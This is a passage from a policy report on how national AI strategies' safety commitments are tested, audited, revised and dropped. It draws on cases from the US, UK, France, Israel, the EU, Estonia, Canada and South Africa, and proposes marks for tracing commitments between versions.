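At 1,600 working hours a year, this comes to about eight full-time posts. The government would need at least ten people, most of them part-time, to have two readers for each of five languages. If a full-time post cost 40,000 US dollars a year, the staff would cost 320,000 dollars a year, or 1.6 million dollars over five years. That is about 0.15 percent of the estimated cost of Kenya's strategy.

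Computing would add little to the cost. If an answer takes 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a million tokens cost 10 dollars, 3,000 answers cost 30 dollars. African languages often need more tokens for the same content, but even five times as many would bring the cost to only 150 dollars per system.

Access to the models would be harder to secure than the money. Many of the African projects relied on free credits from AI companies, which expire and may not be renewed. None of the commercial programmes that Adan and colleagues examined discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. A government buying a system has more leverage than a researcher asking for credits, because it can refuse to sign unless the contract lets its testers use the system before launch, test each new version and publish the results.

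This estimate covers ordinary faults, such as a health chatbot giving dangerous advice. Testers can find many of these by asking questions and reading the answers. Checking whether a model has hidden behaviour or will help with weapons takes rarer skills and sometimes access to the model's internal workings, which few governments could demand as customers. A poorer country would do better to promise the cheaper tests and rely on other institutes for the rest. It could also start with two languages and add others later.

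### Limits that richer countries share

Canada's role in the joint tests was much like Kenya's. It translated and judged answers in Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of it running models in any of the three exercises. National income therefore cannot fully explain who runs the tests. Automated scoring is also a problem for languages outside Africa. In the February 2025 exercise, it disagreed with human judges most often in Japanese, at 18.9 percent.

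Governments everywhere are better at adopting policies than at carrying them out. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55 percent of cases worldwide, and in 45 percent in the Global South. Only 18 percent of countries require the government to disclose its own AI systems. Developers' published results do not supply the missing information, since Stanford HAI finds that makers of the most advanced models rarely report scores on responsible AI benchmarks.

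Kenya and Canada could each show that it can run a test by repeating the part of the February exercise that covered its language and publishing the results. The multilingual part of the exercise used two models that anyone with enough computing power can download, so neither government would have to ask a developer for access.

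## Who checks whether commitments are kept, and what have they found?

Governments report on their own AI strategies, and a few auditors, parliamentarians and researchers have checked those reports or gathered evidence themselves. Auditors in France, Israel and the European Union mostly found unspent money, weak monitoring and missing indicators, and paid much less attention to safety. The most thorough check of a safety commitment was in the United States, where the White House announced in January 2024 that agencies had completed their assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure. Auditors later read all 17 assessments and found that none fully evaluated the level of risk.

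### What each checker can see

| Checker | Can see | Can publish | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | All its own files | Whatever it chooses | Decides for itself what counts as done |
| Supreme audit institution | Internal documents, and officials in interviews | Findings, without sensitive details | Can recommend but not compel |
| Parliamentary committee | Testimony, and updates it requests from ministries | Hearings and reports | Relies on others for detailed checking |
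| Outside researchers | Public sources | Everything they find | Cannot tell unfinished work from unpublished work |

Many governments don't report on their progress. Pelissari and colleagues name Australia, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom as countries that have published progress reports or updates. Canada published its first in 2023, six years after its strategy, with two general elections in between.

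### Three checks on one American commitment

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. Its requirements were firmer than promises in a strategy because they bound federal agencies, but outsiders could check them in much the same way. Nine agencies had 90 days to assess the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity, and send the results to the Department of Homeland Security.

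On the deadline, 29 January 2024, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) listed the risk assessments as "completed" for every sector. It also reported that agencies had finished all other actions due within 90 days.

The White House announced that 21 requirements due by the deadline were complete. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) looked for other evidence and verified 11 as fully implemented and eight as in progress, but could not confirm the other two. It reports a 90 percent success rate by counting work in progress as success, but only 52 percent of the requirements were verifiably finished.

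The researchers could do little with the risk assessments because Homeland Security had not released the details. They accepted that full disclosure might endanger national security.

GAO, Congress's auditor, was able to read all 17 risk assessments. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its auditors took six activities from federal guidance on risk assessment, confirmed the list with experts, and compared each assessment with it.

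| Activity | Assessments that did it fully, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 |
| Identify the potential risks | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 |

Risk combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. Nearly all the assessments left out likelihood, which makes it impossible to set priorities. For example, an AI fault in the national grid might cut off a million homes but be likely only once in 1,000 years, while a fault in a local network might cut off 10,000 homes and be likely every year. The national fault is 100 times worse by impact alone, but it affects an average of 1,000 homes a year while the local fault affects 10,000, so the local one should probably come first.

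The White House and the auditors were both right, since the agencies had submitted the 17 required documents, but the documents did not serve the purpose of a risk assessment. The agencies had some excuse because they had only 90 days and Homeland Security's initial guidance did not cover all six activities. An agency could have followed that guidance faithfully and still produced an incomplete assessment.

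Under this report's checklist, "submit a risk assessment by 29 January 2024" is a delivery commitment, and the agencies kept it. If the order had also required a rating of likelihood and impact for every risk, assessments without those ratings would have been incomplete.

Secrecy limited the audit too. The auditors did not say which sectors particular findings were about, so the public cannot tell whether the assessment for water was better or worse than the one for electricity.

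In October 2024, while the audit was still under way, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due in the order's first year. The audit came out seven weeks later. Homeland Security agreed to improve its guidance, but by February 2026 President Trump had rescinded the order and the department had paused related work pending a wider review of infrastructure policy. GAO still listed the recommendation as open that month, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027.

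### What "completed" can mean

The British government published its own account of the AI Opportunities Action Plan after one year. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers count 38 of the 50 actions as met, or 76 percent. A public dashboard shows progress on each action, which is more than most governments offer. The prime minister's own data science team built it, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

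The safety section of the progress report lists these results, among others:

- 240 million pounds for the AI Security Institute
- over 100 researchers at the institute, and 30 frontier models tested
- a roadmap for independent checks on AI products
- an 11 million pound fund for new ways of checking AI, with applications opening in spring 2026
- a call for evidence on the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for trying out AI products that current rules hinder

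The count of 30 models is the most useful of these because the plan set no number, and readers can compare next year's count with this one. But the government doesn't report how many serious faults the institute found or how many the developers fixed. The roadmap is a document, and the call for evidence asks people for their views, which the government could collect without ever opening the Growth Lab.

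The health figures have a similar gap because they measure adoption, not safety. The government reports that AI now assists with a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, but it does not report how often the software missed a disease or raised a false alarm.

The report also admits shortfalls. The government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, according to *AI report card update* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth* (Hersey, 2026) also finds the least progress on regulation. Meeting all of these recommendations might not have made AI safer, though, because much of the plan's section on regulation is about helping companies innovate. It includes, for example, annual reports on how regulators enable safe innovation, which they had yet to publish.

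Spending figures can be just as ambiguous. Israel's State Comptroller, the country's supreme audit institution, found that the government had "realised" 76 percent of its budget for AI in Hebrew and Arabic, or 138 million of 180 million shekels. The 138 million included a 37 million shekel contract, signed on the last day of the programme's first phase, for a language model that did not yet exist. Without that contract, the rate falls to 56 percent.

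| Claim | What had happened | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| US: risk assessments "completed" | Agencies submitted 17 documents | A full evaluation of the level of risk in any of them |
| UK: steps towards an AI Growth Lab | The government asked for evidence | The lab |
| Israel: 76 percent of language budget "realised" | Officials had signed contracts | Work worth 37 million shekels |

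A progress report would be much clearer if it used separate labels for "document published", "money spent", "system in use" and "result measured".

### France's two audits

France's Court of Accounts has audited the national AI strategy twice, and EUROSAI reprints the summaries of both audits. The April 2023 audit covered the research part of the strategy from 2018 to 2022. The auditors used statistical methods to analyse large databases of publications and other records, held interviews and focus groups, and consulted AI researchers.

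The auditors found that the French government had carried out most of the planned research measures, but there was no proof that these had strengthened France's position. The country had barely held tenth place out of 47 for AI publications. The auditors also acknowledged that research takes a long time to show results.

Their findings on monitoring were harsher. Officials had developed a performance model for the strategy but had not used it. There was no annual progress report, and the national coordinator could not check spending or correct problems. A researcher could not have discovered any of this from the strategy alone.

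The November 2025 audit covered the whole strategy. It found that the government had launched the second phase without first evaluating the research phase. The government allocated 1.1 billion euros for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had announced, and had used only 35 percent of the budget by 30 June 2025. The Court asked for stronger oversight across ministries and an in-depth assessment of results. In 2023 it had already asked for shared objectives, priority indicators and a budget document that would allow monitoring, but the government still had much of that work to do two and a half years later.

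Safety was a small part of both audits. One of the four main questions in 2023 was whether the strategy had led researchers to pay more attention to ethical issues, meaning trustworthy AI and AI that uses few resources. The auditors asked researchers, who said they gave these issues little thought. Their answers are evidence about attitudes, and nobody tested an AI system. In 2025 the Court reported "significant progress" on trust and resource use, but the summary includes no figure to support this.

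The plan for the second phase budgeted 111 million euros of public money for "trusted AI", about 7 percent of the total. This gave the auditors something more concrete to check, but the summary of the 2025 audit gives neither the amount spent nor what it achieved. The Court's recommendation on trust, to "implement and pursue commitments to trustworthy, frugal and sustainable AI", has no indicator and would be graded as an aspiration.

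### Israel's missing strategy

Israel's State Comptroller examined national preparedness for AI between June 2023 and March 2024. The government had never approved a long-term strategy, so the auditors had few official targets to use. They compared the government's actions with its own resolutions and with the recommendations of two expert groups.

Most of the findings concern money and leadership. By the end of 2023 the government had used 40 percent of the budget for the programme's first phase, 220 million of about 550 million shekels. It had used 11 percent of the budget for high-performance computing. No single body was in charge of a national programme or responsible for checking its progress.

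In its one clear finding on oversight, the audit reported that the innovation and justice ministries had drawn up principles for AI policy, regulation and ethics, but that the government had not approved them by the time the audit ended. The Comptroller recommended updating the principles and submitting them for approval. A check that only counted documents would have given the ministries full credit for the principles, even though they did not yet have the government's authority.

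The Comptroller also used international rankings, such as the Tortoise index, in which Israel fell from fifth to ninth place between 2019 and 2024. The index ranks countries on investment, innovation and application, not safety.

### The European Court of Auditors

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, published a special report on AI in May 2024. The auditors examined how the European Commission had coordinated the 2018 and 2021 plans, its regulatory reforms, and its funding for research and for spreading AI (Pingen, 2024, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*).

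Auditors found that the EU had underspent on AI by 600 million euros because the start of its research programme was delayed in 2021, according to Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). The shortfall equals 60 percent of the Commission's target for a single year. The auditors also found that the EU lacked performance indicators and an accurate overview of the AI projects it had funded, and that it did too little to follow up on projects after they ended.

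Monitoring of investment towards the EU's larger target, 20 billion euros of public and private investment a year, was not systematic, according to EU Reporter. Without systematic data, it is hard to check whether the target was met, even though it specifies an amount and a date.

The auditors credited the EU with taking early steps to explore AI risks, which led to the AI Act. The Act was about to become law, so they could not yet check whether it protected anyone. Their interest in regulation was partly economic, since they also asked whether reforms stimulated investment in data and trustworthy AI.

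The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed that research projects need measurable targets and indicators, but added that these should not create extra burdens for the people running the projects. That is a fair concern for a small research team, which could spend more time on reporting than it is worth, but a weaker excuse for the Commission, which needs a list of the projects it funds anyway.

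### American requirements before and after 2023

In a 2022 white paper for Stanford HAI, Lawrence, Cui and Ho looked for public evidence that the US government had implemented each AI requirement in executive orders and legislation predating Biden's order. Stanford HAI later built on this research to track Biden's order. Its tracker records each requirement's deadline, any duty to report, and whether the task is "time-boxed, open-ended, or ongoing".

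In the 2022 study, the researchers could verify less than 40 percent of the requirements. Of the agencies they examined, 88 percent had failed to provide plans identifying their powers to regulate AI, and roughly half or more had not filed a required inventory of their AI systems.

When GAO reviewed federal agencies in 2023, it told 15 of them to correct or complete their AI inventories and 12 to carry out AI requirements in full. Missing evidence alone does not prove that an agency failed to do the work, but these findings show that the problem went beyond a failure to publish. It also affects any promise to test every system, because an agency needs a complete inventory to know which systems to test.

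Trackers of the 2025 AI Action Plan are less developed. The Wilson Center's one-year review is the most detailed, but it could not verify progress on about a third of the recommendations. Justin Curl compiled an online inventory of roughly 125 to 150 actions by agency. He used an AI model to tag them, then checked each by hand. The inventory is a good starting point for parliamentary questions because it shows which agency to ask. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* describes several recommendations that agencies have turned into working programmes, mainly for infrastructure, research, staff training and government IT.

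Tracking a plan line by line can also miss important safety measures outside it. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, argue that the White House's response to security weaknesses has moved away from the plan. The framework for pre-release access to models, for instance, came from a later executive order. A tracker limited to the plan's bullets would neither credit the government for the framework nor reveal that its text is secret.

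GAO has continued to work on AI, though not always on safety. According to CDO Magazine, it has identified 94 government-wide requirements on federal AI use, which would make a good basis for a new tracker. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers analysts a framework for assessing how competitive the country is. A March 2026 review is closer to safety. According to HSToday's *GAO*, auditors asked a panel of experts to list AI's privacy risks and compared the list with official guidance. They recommended that the White House budget office fill the gaps, and the office did not comment.

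### What parliaments do with the findings

Auditors and researchers cannot force a government to act. Of the 19 agencies that received recommendations in the 2023 review, ten agreed with them, and the others agreed in part, took no position or disagreed. Auditors also wanted the White House science office to tell each agency whether it counted as an "implementing agency" with authority to regulate AI. The office disagreed, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*. Without a settled list of these agencies, nobody can work out how many have complied.

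Legislatures have more power to demand answers. After the 2022 study and the press coverage that followed, Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates. Biden's October 2023 executive order had clearer tasks, deadlines and reporting duties than earlier orders, and Stanford HAI suggests that the administration had learned from the criticism. The researchers are judging their own influence, but the timing fits their account.

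In France, the deputy Antoine Valentin sent the minister for AI a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, that compared the government's announcements, including 109 billion euros of investment, with the findings of the Court's 2025 audit. Such audits let a deputy ask a minister to explain figures that the deputy could not have produced alone.

A hearing is less useful when nobody has done the detailed work beforehand. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, testified to the House Science Committee about the Action Plan. According to the Wilson Center, he reduced it to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, energy dominance and exporting American technology. Safety is not among them, and the plan has no dates for its safety actions, so committee members could not have pointed to a missed deadline.

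### How much of the checking concerned safety

| Check | Main subject | What it covered on safety or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2023 audit | Research | Researchers' attention to trustworthy AI |
| France, 2025 audit | Whole strategy, especially budget and adoption | Brief finding of progress on trust |
| Israel, 2024 audit | Leadership, budget, computing and skills | Policy principles without government approval |
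| EU, 2024 audit | Coordination and investment | Early work on risks and regulation |
| US, Stanford review of 2024 | First requirements of Biden's order | Whether agencies had acted, but rarely how well |
| US, 2024 audit | AI risks to critical infrastructure | The content of all 17 risk assessments |
| UK, 2026 self-report | Growth, infrastructure and adoption | Money, staff, models tested and documents |
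| Estonia, 2025 overview | AI in public bodies | Risk assessment, testing and security |

The pattern partly reflects which records and targets were available to auditors. Spending is documented, and most strategies set their targets for research, skills or adoption. Before auditors can examine a promise of "trustworthy AI", they have to find or invent a standard, as the American auditors did for risk assessments.

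Estonia's National Audit Office used a simpler method, a survey of 58 public bodies, and 48 replied. EUROSAI reprinted these findings too. Twenty-nine bodies said they had assessed the risks of developing or using AI. Those that had built their own systems usually checked them once they were in use. Eighteen relied on user feedback, six used independent testing and four had regular audits. Of the 41 bodies using ready-made foreign AI products, 33 had no internal rules for using them correctly and securely.

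These answers are self-reports collected by an auditor, and the American case is a good reason not to assume that all 29 risk assessments are sound. The auditors could read a random sample of them with far less work than a full audit. They could also repeat the survey every two years, which would give Estonia's government a baseline for a promise such as "By the end of 2028, every public body that uses AI will have rules for its safe use."

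## What happens to commitments when a strategy is revised, replaced or withdrawn?

Estonia holds a parliamentary election in 2027, and the next government could publish a strategy that omits a promise set for the end of 2028. Strictly speaking, nobody would have broken the promise, because the government would have dropped it before the deadline.

A revision can also keep a promise but change its meaning. The invented ministry uses 20 AI systems on benefit claims and promises to test all of them by the end of 2028. Suppose a new edition of the strategy in mid-2027 promises to test only the "high-risk" systems. If eight of the 20 are high-risk and the ministry has tested seven of those and no others, its progress rises from 35 to 88 percent without any new tests. The new wording may be better policy, since testing a system that sorts the post is hardly urgent. But people who read only the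 new edition will not learn that the promise used to cover 12 more systems.

### Tracing a commitment between versions

Evaluators can deal with both problems by keeping records, starting with a dated copy of every version, including drafts, press releases and web pages, because governments move and delete them. The White House, for example, removed the Biden administration's AI pages from its website when President Trump took office, and they are now in the National Archives.

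The second step is to give every commitment a number that stays the same even if the government rearranges the strategy's chapters. When a new version comes out, the evaluator looks for each commitment's successor, copies out both wordings and applies one of seven marks.

| Mark | Meaning | The ministry's promise in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Same substance | Test all 20 systems by the end of 2028 |
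| Sharpened | Easier to check or more demanding | The same, and publish the results |
| Weakened | Harder to check, less demanding or later | Test the high-risk systems by 2030 |
| Merged | Part of a broader commitment | Run a quality programme for all government software |
| Renamed | New words for the same task | "Assure" the 20 systems, using the same tests |
| Dropped | No successor | Nothing |
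| Fulfilled | Done before the revision | Nothing needed, as the ministry has tested all 20 |

"Kept" means only that the promise is still in the text. Whether the government has acted on it is a separate question.

The hardest choice is usually whether to classify a commitment as "renamed" or "weakened". A useful test is whether the same evidence would show if the ministry had kept each version. For example, if a list of 20 test reports would prove that it had kept both the old promise and the new one, the commitment has only been renamed.

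New commitments get new numbers and do not cancel out dropped ones. Suppose a government makes ten commitments, fulfils four, drops four and leaves two open. It has fulfilled 40 percent of its commitments, but it could report 67 percent by counting only the six it did not drop.

### The American order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was about the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and signed a replacement the same week. The Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* states that the new order's policy is to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The policy's aims include national security and "human flourishing", but the sentence setting it out does not mention safety. The order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan, which the White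 House published in July 2025.

Most of the old order's first-year tasks would count as fulfilled, at least by the Biden White House's own account. Its continuing duties would count as dropped unless another rule also required them. But a later government can undo fulfilled tasks. The replacement order created a mechanism to "purge" actions that agencies had already taken under the old one, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, puts it. An evaluator should date each mark and note if a later government undoes the work.

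The replacement order did not require officials to publish the results of that review. A published list would have shown which safety measures survived. Without one, an outsider has to check each agency separately, and a missing web page could mean that the agency cancelled a guideline or only moved it.

### One American institute, three names

The US AI Safety Institute kept its original name for about four months after the order ended. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to a White House fact sheet. The centre was soon renamed again to match.

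| Period | Name | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Until June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Understand and define the risks of AI, and advise on reducing them |
| From June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems" |
| By October 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | The same, for "commercial SI systems" |

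The second change only renamed the centre. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's role in almost the same sentence that NIST (2025) used after the first change, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The first change is harder to assess, and observers disagreed about it. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) argues that the new name marks a shift from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's explanation supports Carvao's view. MeriTalk reported that the secretary complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

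The list of tasks also gives MacKenzie some support. The centre was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to make voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows American innovation policy. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that it would also continue to evaluate safety and vulnerabilities. The disagreement largely disappears if each commitment is assessed separately. The testing of models was renamed, while the broader duty to study AI's risks and advise on reducing them was weakened.

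<br>

Comparing texts does not reveal everything that has changed at the centre, because some changes did not require a new mandate. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

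The centre either never stopped publishing entirely or has started again. A NIST news list includes an item on a Chinese model released in August 2026 and a draft guide to evaluating "SI-driven uplift", meaning how much a system adds to what people can do. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A yearly count of the centre's published evaluations would show the trend better than its name or mandate.

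The new vocabulary also makes commitments harder to trace. Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the September order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged but creates a terminology problem for governance programmes. A search for "AI" will now miss some new federal documents, and "CAISI" is also the usual abbreviation for Canada's safety institute. The change may also have left legislation out of date. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and the centre's name changed about three months later.

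### From safety to security in Britain

Britain was the first to rename its AI Safety Institute, in February 2025. The government had set it up in November 2023 to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from unexpected advances in AI. The renamed AI Security Institute was to concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change, but the government announced that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

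The abbreviation AISI stayed the same, so a reader could easily miss the change. "Renamed" is the right mark for the testing of advanced models, since the institute continued this work and its funding has grown. The part of the remit that covers social harms was probably weakened. The original institute listed effects on society among its research priorities, but a body that concentrates on security has less reason to check whether a hiring tool treats women unfairly. The institute's later publications would be better evidence on this point than its name.

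### Canada, Germany and Brazil

The closest thing to a safety commitment in Canada's original 2017 AI strategy was a goal to develop "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI, and nobody could have checked whether it was met. The 2026 strategy has ten safety actions, although none has a deadline.

The funding for Canada's safety institute shows why governments should explain changes to their commitments. It is unclear from the 2026 strategy whether its 50 million dollars is in addition to the earlier promise of the same sum over five years, though the government could clarify this in one sentence. If the money is new, the earlier promise has been fulfilled or is still running, and the government has added to it. If it is the same money, the promise is now weaker because it no longer has an end date.

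Germany comes closest to good practice. Its 2020 update to the November 2018 strategy also analysed the original, as Pelissari and colleagues note. The update raised planned federal spending up to 2025 from 3 to 5 billion euros, so the main economic commitment became more demanding. On safety, the 2018 strategy had promised to write a roadmap for AI standards with the standards body DIN. The roadmap came out shortly before the update, so this commitment counts as fulfilled. The same coalition was in office throughout and had its own record to defend, which probably helped.

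Brazil's science ministry designed its 2021 AI strategy as a "living" document to be updated regularly, according to Pelissari and colleagues, who contributed to a revision. In 2024 the government published a separate investment plan without repealing the strategy. The strategy has nine headings and the plan has five, one of which covers support for regulation and governance.

Brazil's 2021 strategy suggested a limit on false matches by facial recognition systems that public agencies buy. If the 2024 plan omits that limit, an evaluator could easily mark it "dropped", which would be wrong because the 2021 strategy remains in place. But officials who work from the 2024 plan may never look at the older document. The AI observatory that Brazil launched in 2024, partly to monitor the strategy, could publish a table showing which document now governs each action.

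### Egypt, Mauritius and the African Union

Egypt adopted its first strategy in 2020 and launched a second edition in January 2025. Governance moved from a supporting "enabler" in the first edition to one of six main pillars in the second, but a more prominent place in the document is not enough for the mark "sharpened". The second edition's best-known targets are economic, including 30,000 AI specialists and more than 250 AI companies. Between the two editions, Egypt finished at least one piece of its ethics work by publishing a charter for responsible AI.

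Mauritius shows why "merged" needs a separate mark. Its 2018 strategy proposed an AI council, but in 2021 Parliament instead created an Emerging Technologies Council, with AI as one of several subjects. An evaluator who searched only for an AI council would wrongly conclude that the government had dropped the idea. The government could use the planned update of the strategy to explain what became of each proposal, which after so many years would be more useful than a new list of principles.

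The African Union has the opposite problem of too many documents. *Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) analyses 99 of its policy texts and statements from 2017 to 2024. The early texts include the claim that AI is "the last invention of humanity", while the 2024 texts contain directives for particular sectors. Most of the 99 are broader digital policies or communiqués, and Turobov finds overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination among them.

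Safety promises can disappear from a series of policy documents without anyone revoking them. Turobov reports that the African Union proposed a Pan-African Charter on Ethical AI in 2018 and a working group to study a common African position on AI in 2019. Turobov's study follows the language of the documents over time but does not trace individual promises. If each proposal had a permanent number, the Union's staff would have to record whether the charter had been written, absorbed into the 2024 continental strategy or abandoned.

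### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment in April 2026 and withdrew it because some of its references did not exist.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March and 1 April | Cabinet approves the draft for public comment |
| 10 April | The government publishes it, with comments due by 10 June |
| 26 April | Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, announces its withdrawal |
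| 26 May | Malatsi briefs a parliamentary committee on an expert panel and a new timetable |
| 5 June | The government announces that Cabinet has approved the withdrawal |
| 12 June | A notice in the Government Gazette makes it official |

The draft had as many as six false references, which the news site News24 discovered, according to ITWeb (2026). Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that the most plausible explanation was the inclusion of AI-generated citations. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), Malatsi said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility. The department suspended two officials while it investigated.

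Withdrawing the whole draft was a severe response to six invented references in about 86 pages. According to Channel Africa, Malatsi told the committee that much of the content had not been significantly challenged, so the department could have corrected the reference list and continued the consultation. But a policy meant to set standards for the ethical use of AI would have had little authority if its own drafters had used AI carelessly and without disclosing it. Readers also could not tell which of the draft's arguments relied on the invented sources.

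The withdrawal did not break any safety commitments, because the government had not yet made any. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) records that the department had called the draft a "work-in-progress" and a point of departure. None of the seven marks therefore applies. The country did lose a timetable. The law firm Michalsons had expected draft rules on AI that poses an unacceptable risk by late 2026 and a final policy by March 2027.

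The replacement timetable has already slipped. In May the department planned to send a new draft to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). It still hoped to finish the policy by the end of the financial year in March 2027. That was unrealistic, because another 60-day consultation would have left at most a few weeks to read the comments and rewrite the text. By late October, the draft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). The original plan allowed about 11 months from publication to final policy. At the same pace, South Africa would have a policy in early 2028, a year later than planned.

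South Africa is also missing from the World Bank's map of economies with a national AI strategy. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*, calls this a direct consequence of the draft's collapse. That is true only if the Bank counts drafts, since the country had no adopted strategy even before the draft was withdrawn.

The withdrawal was very well documented. According to ITWeb, the notice of 12 June identifies the earlier notice by number and date and withdraws it "in its entirety". SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that Cabinet's stated reason was to rework the policy so that it achieves its goals and sets national standards on ethical use. The one flaw is that the formal withdrawal came two days after the comment period ended, so for more than six weeks the public was officially invited to comment on a draft that the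 minister had disowned.

### Do governments drop safety promises more often?

These cases are too few to tell, and they point in different directions.

| Case | Safety commitments | Economic commitments |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Continuing duties dropped, institute's remit partly weakened | Some kept |
| Britain, 2025 | Model testing renamed, work on social harms probably weakened | Not affected by the renaming |
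| Canada, 2017 to 2026 | Added | Added |
| Germany, 2018 to 2020 | Standards roadmap fulfilled | Spending target raised |
| Brazil, 2021 to 2024 | Unclear | Large budget added |
| South Africa, 2026 | Never adopted | Never adopted |

The best evidence that safety commitments are more vulnerable than other commitments comes from the United States. Biden's order also required a pilot scheme to share computing power and data with researchers, and that scheme survived into Trump's 2025 action plan. But one change of president is not enough to establish a general rule, especially when the new president had campaigned against his predecessor's order.

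Suppose governments drop or weaken 20 percent of economic commitments and 30 percent of safety commitments at each revision. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need roughly 300 commitments of each kind. At ten safety commitments per strategy, that means about 30 revised strategies. They would probably need more, because commitments in the same document tend to be kept, weakened or dropped together.

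Vague wording would also bias the count. If a government lowers a target from 60 to 40 percent, the weakening is obvious. But a sentence about "promoting trustworthy AI" would be marked "kept" as long as it stayed in every edition, even if the staff and money behind it disappeared. Safety commitments are vaguer than economic ones in most of the strategies examined so far, so a simple comparison would probably understate how much safety work governments abandon.

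### The case for changing course

A government that never revised its AI strategy would serve its citizens badly. Germany wrote its first strategy in 2018, four years before ChatGPT came out, when no official could have set sensible targets for chatbots. A five-year plan written today could be just as outdated by its third year. If a ministry has promised to test facial recognition systems and the serious errors now come from AI agents, it should move its testers to agents.

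An election can also be a good reason to drop commitments. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so President Trump was keeping a promise to voters when he dropped the previous government's commitments. A new government is free to do this when a strategy has no legal force, and evaluators should not treat every change as a failure.

Governments should be able to change the targets in their strategies, because officials held to a fixed text would spend money on targets that no longer matter. Some defenders of fixed targets would object that a government can always find a technological excuse for abandoning a target it is about to miss. That is a real danger, so governments that change their targets should have to account for the old ones.

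### What honest revision needs

An honest revision comes with a public list that gives the old wording, the new wording and the mark for every numbered commitment in the old version. Dropped commitments matter most because readers of the new text cannot see them. For Canada's ten safety actions, the list would fit on two or three pages.

Each change also needs a reason specific to that commitment, such as "We now test only high-risk systems because the other 12 do not affect anyone's benefits." A journalist or a claimants' group can dispute that claim, whereas "AI has moved on" would fit almost any change.

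The government should also publish a final report on the old targets, using the old definitions. The invented ministry started with four of 20 systems tested. If it made its promise at the beginning of 2026, steady progress would have brought it to 12 by mid-2027, but it had tested only seven. The report would show that the ministry was well behind when the government changed the promise, and this delay might be the real reason for the change. If the new version uses a different indicator, officials should measure both for at least a year, so that the new series has a baseline and the old one does not stop abruptly.

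Germany's 2020 update partly served as such a report because it analysed the first strategy. France, by contrast, launched the second phase of its strategy without first evaluating the research phase. If a government publishes none of this, outsiders with saved copies of the documents can still list the changes, but only officials can explain the reasons, and often only they have the final figures.

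## Can safety itself be measured, or only the work done for it?

Even when a government publishes final figures for its old safety commitments, most will be counts of work done. Britain reports that its AI Security Institute has tested 30 frontier models, and Kenya's governance indicators count policies and laws. Governments could partly measure whether AI harms fewer people, but each available measure has a serious flaw, and the worst harms are the hardest to measure.

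### Why governments count outputs

An official who promises 12 test reports can make sure they are produced and will have the count in time for the next budget. Harm is much harder to count. A wrongful refusal of benefits may be discovered only after a year of appeals, and a court or charity may hold the record. People may then disagree about whether the AI system, the official who used it or the law was to blame. An accident that safety work prevents leaves no record.

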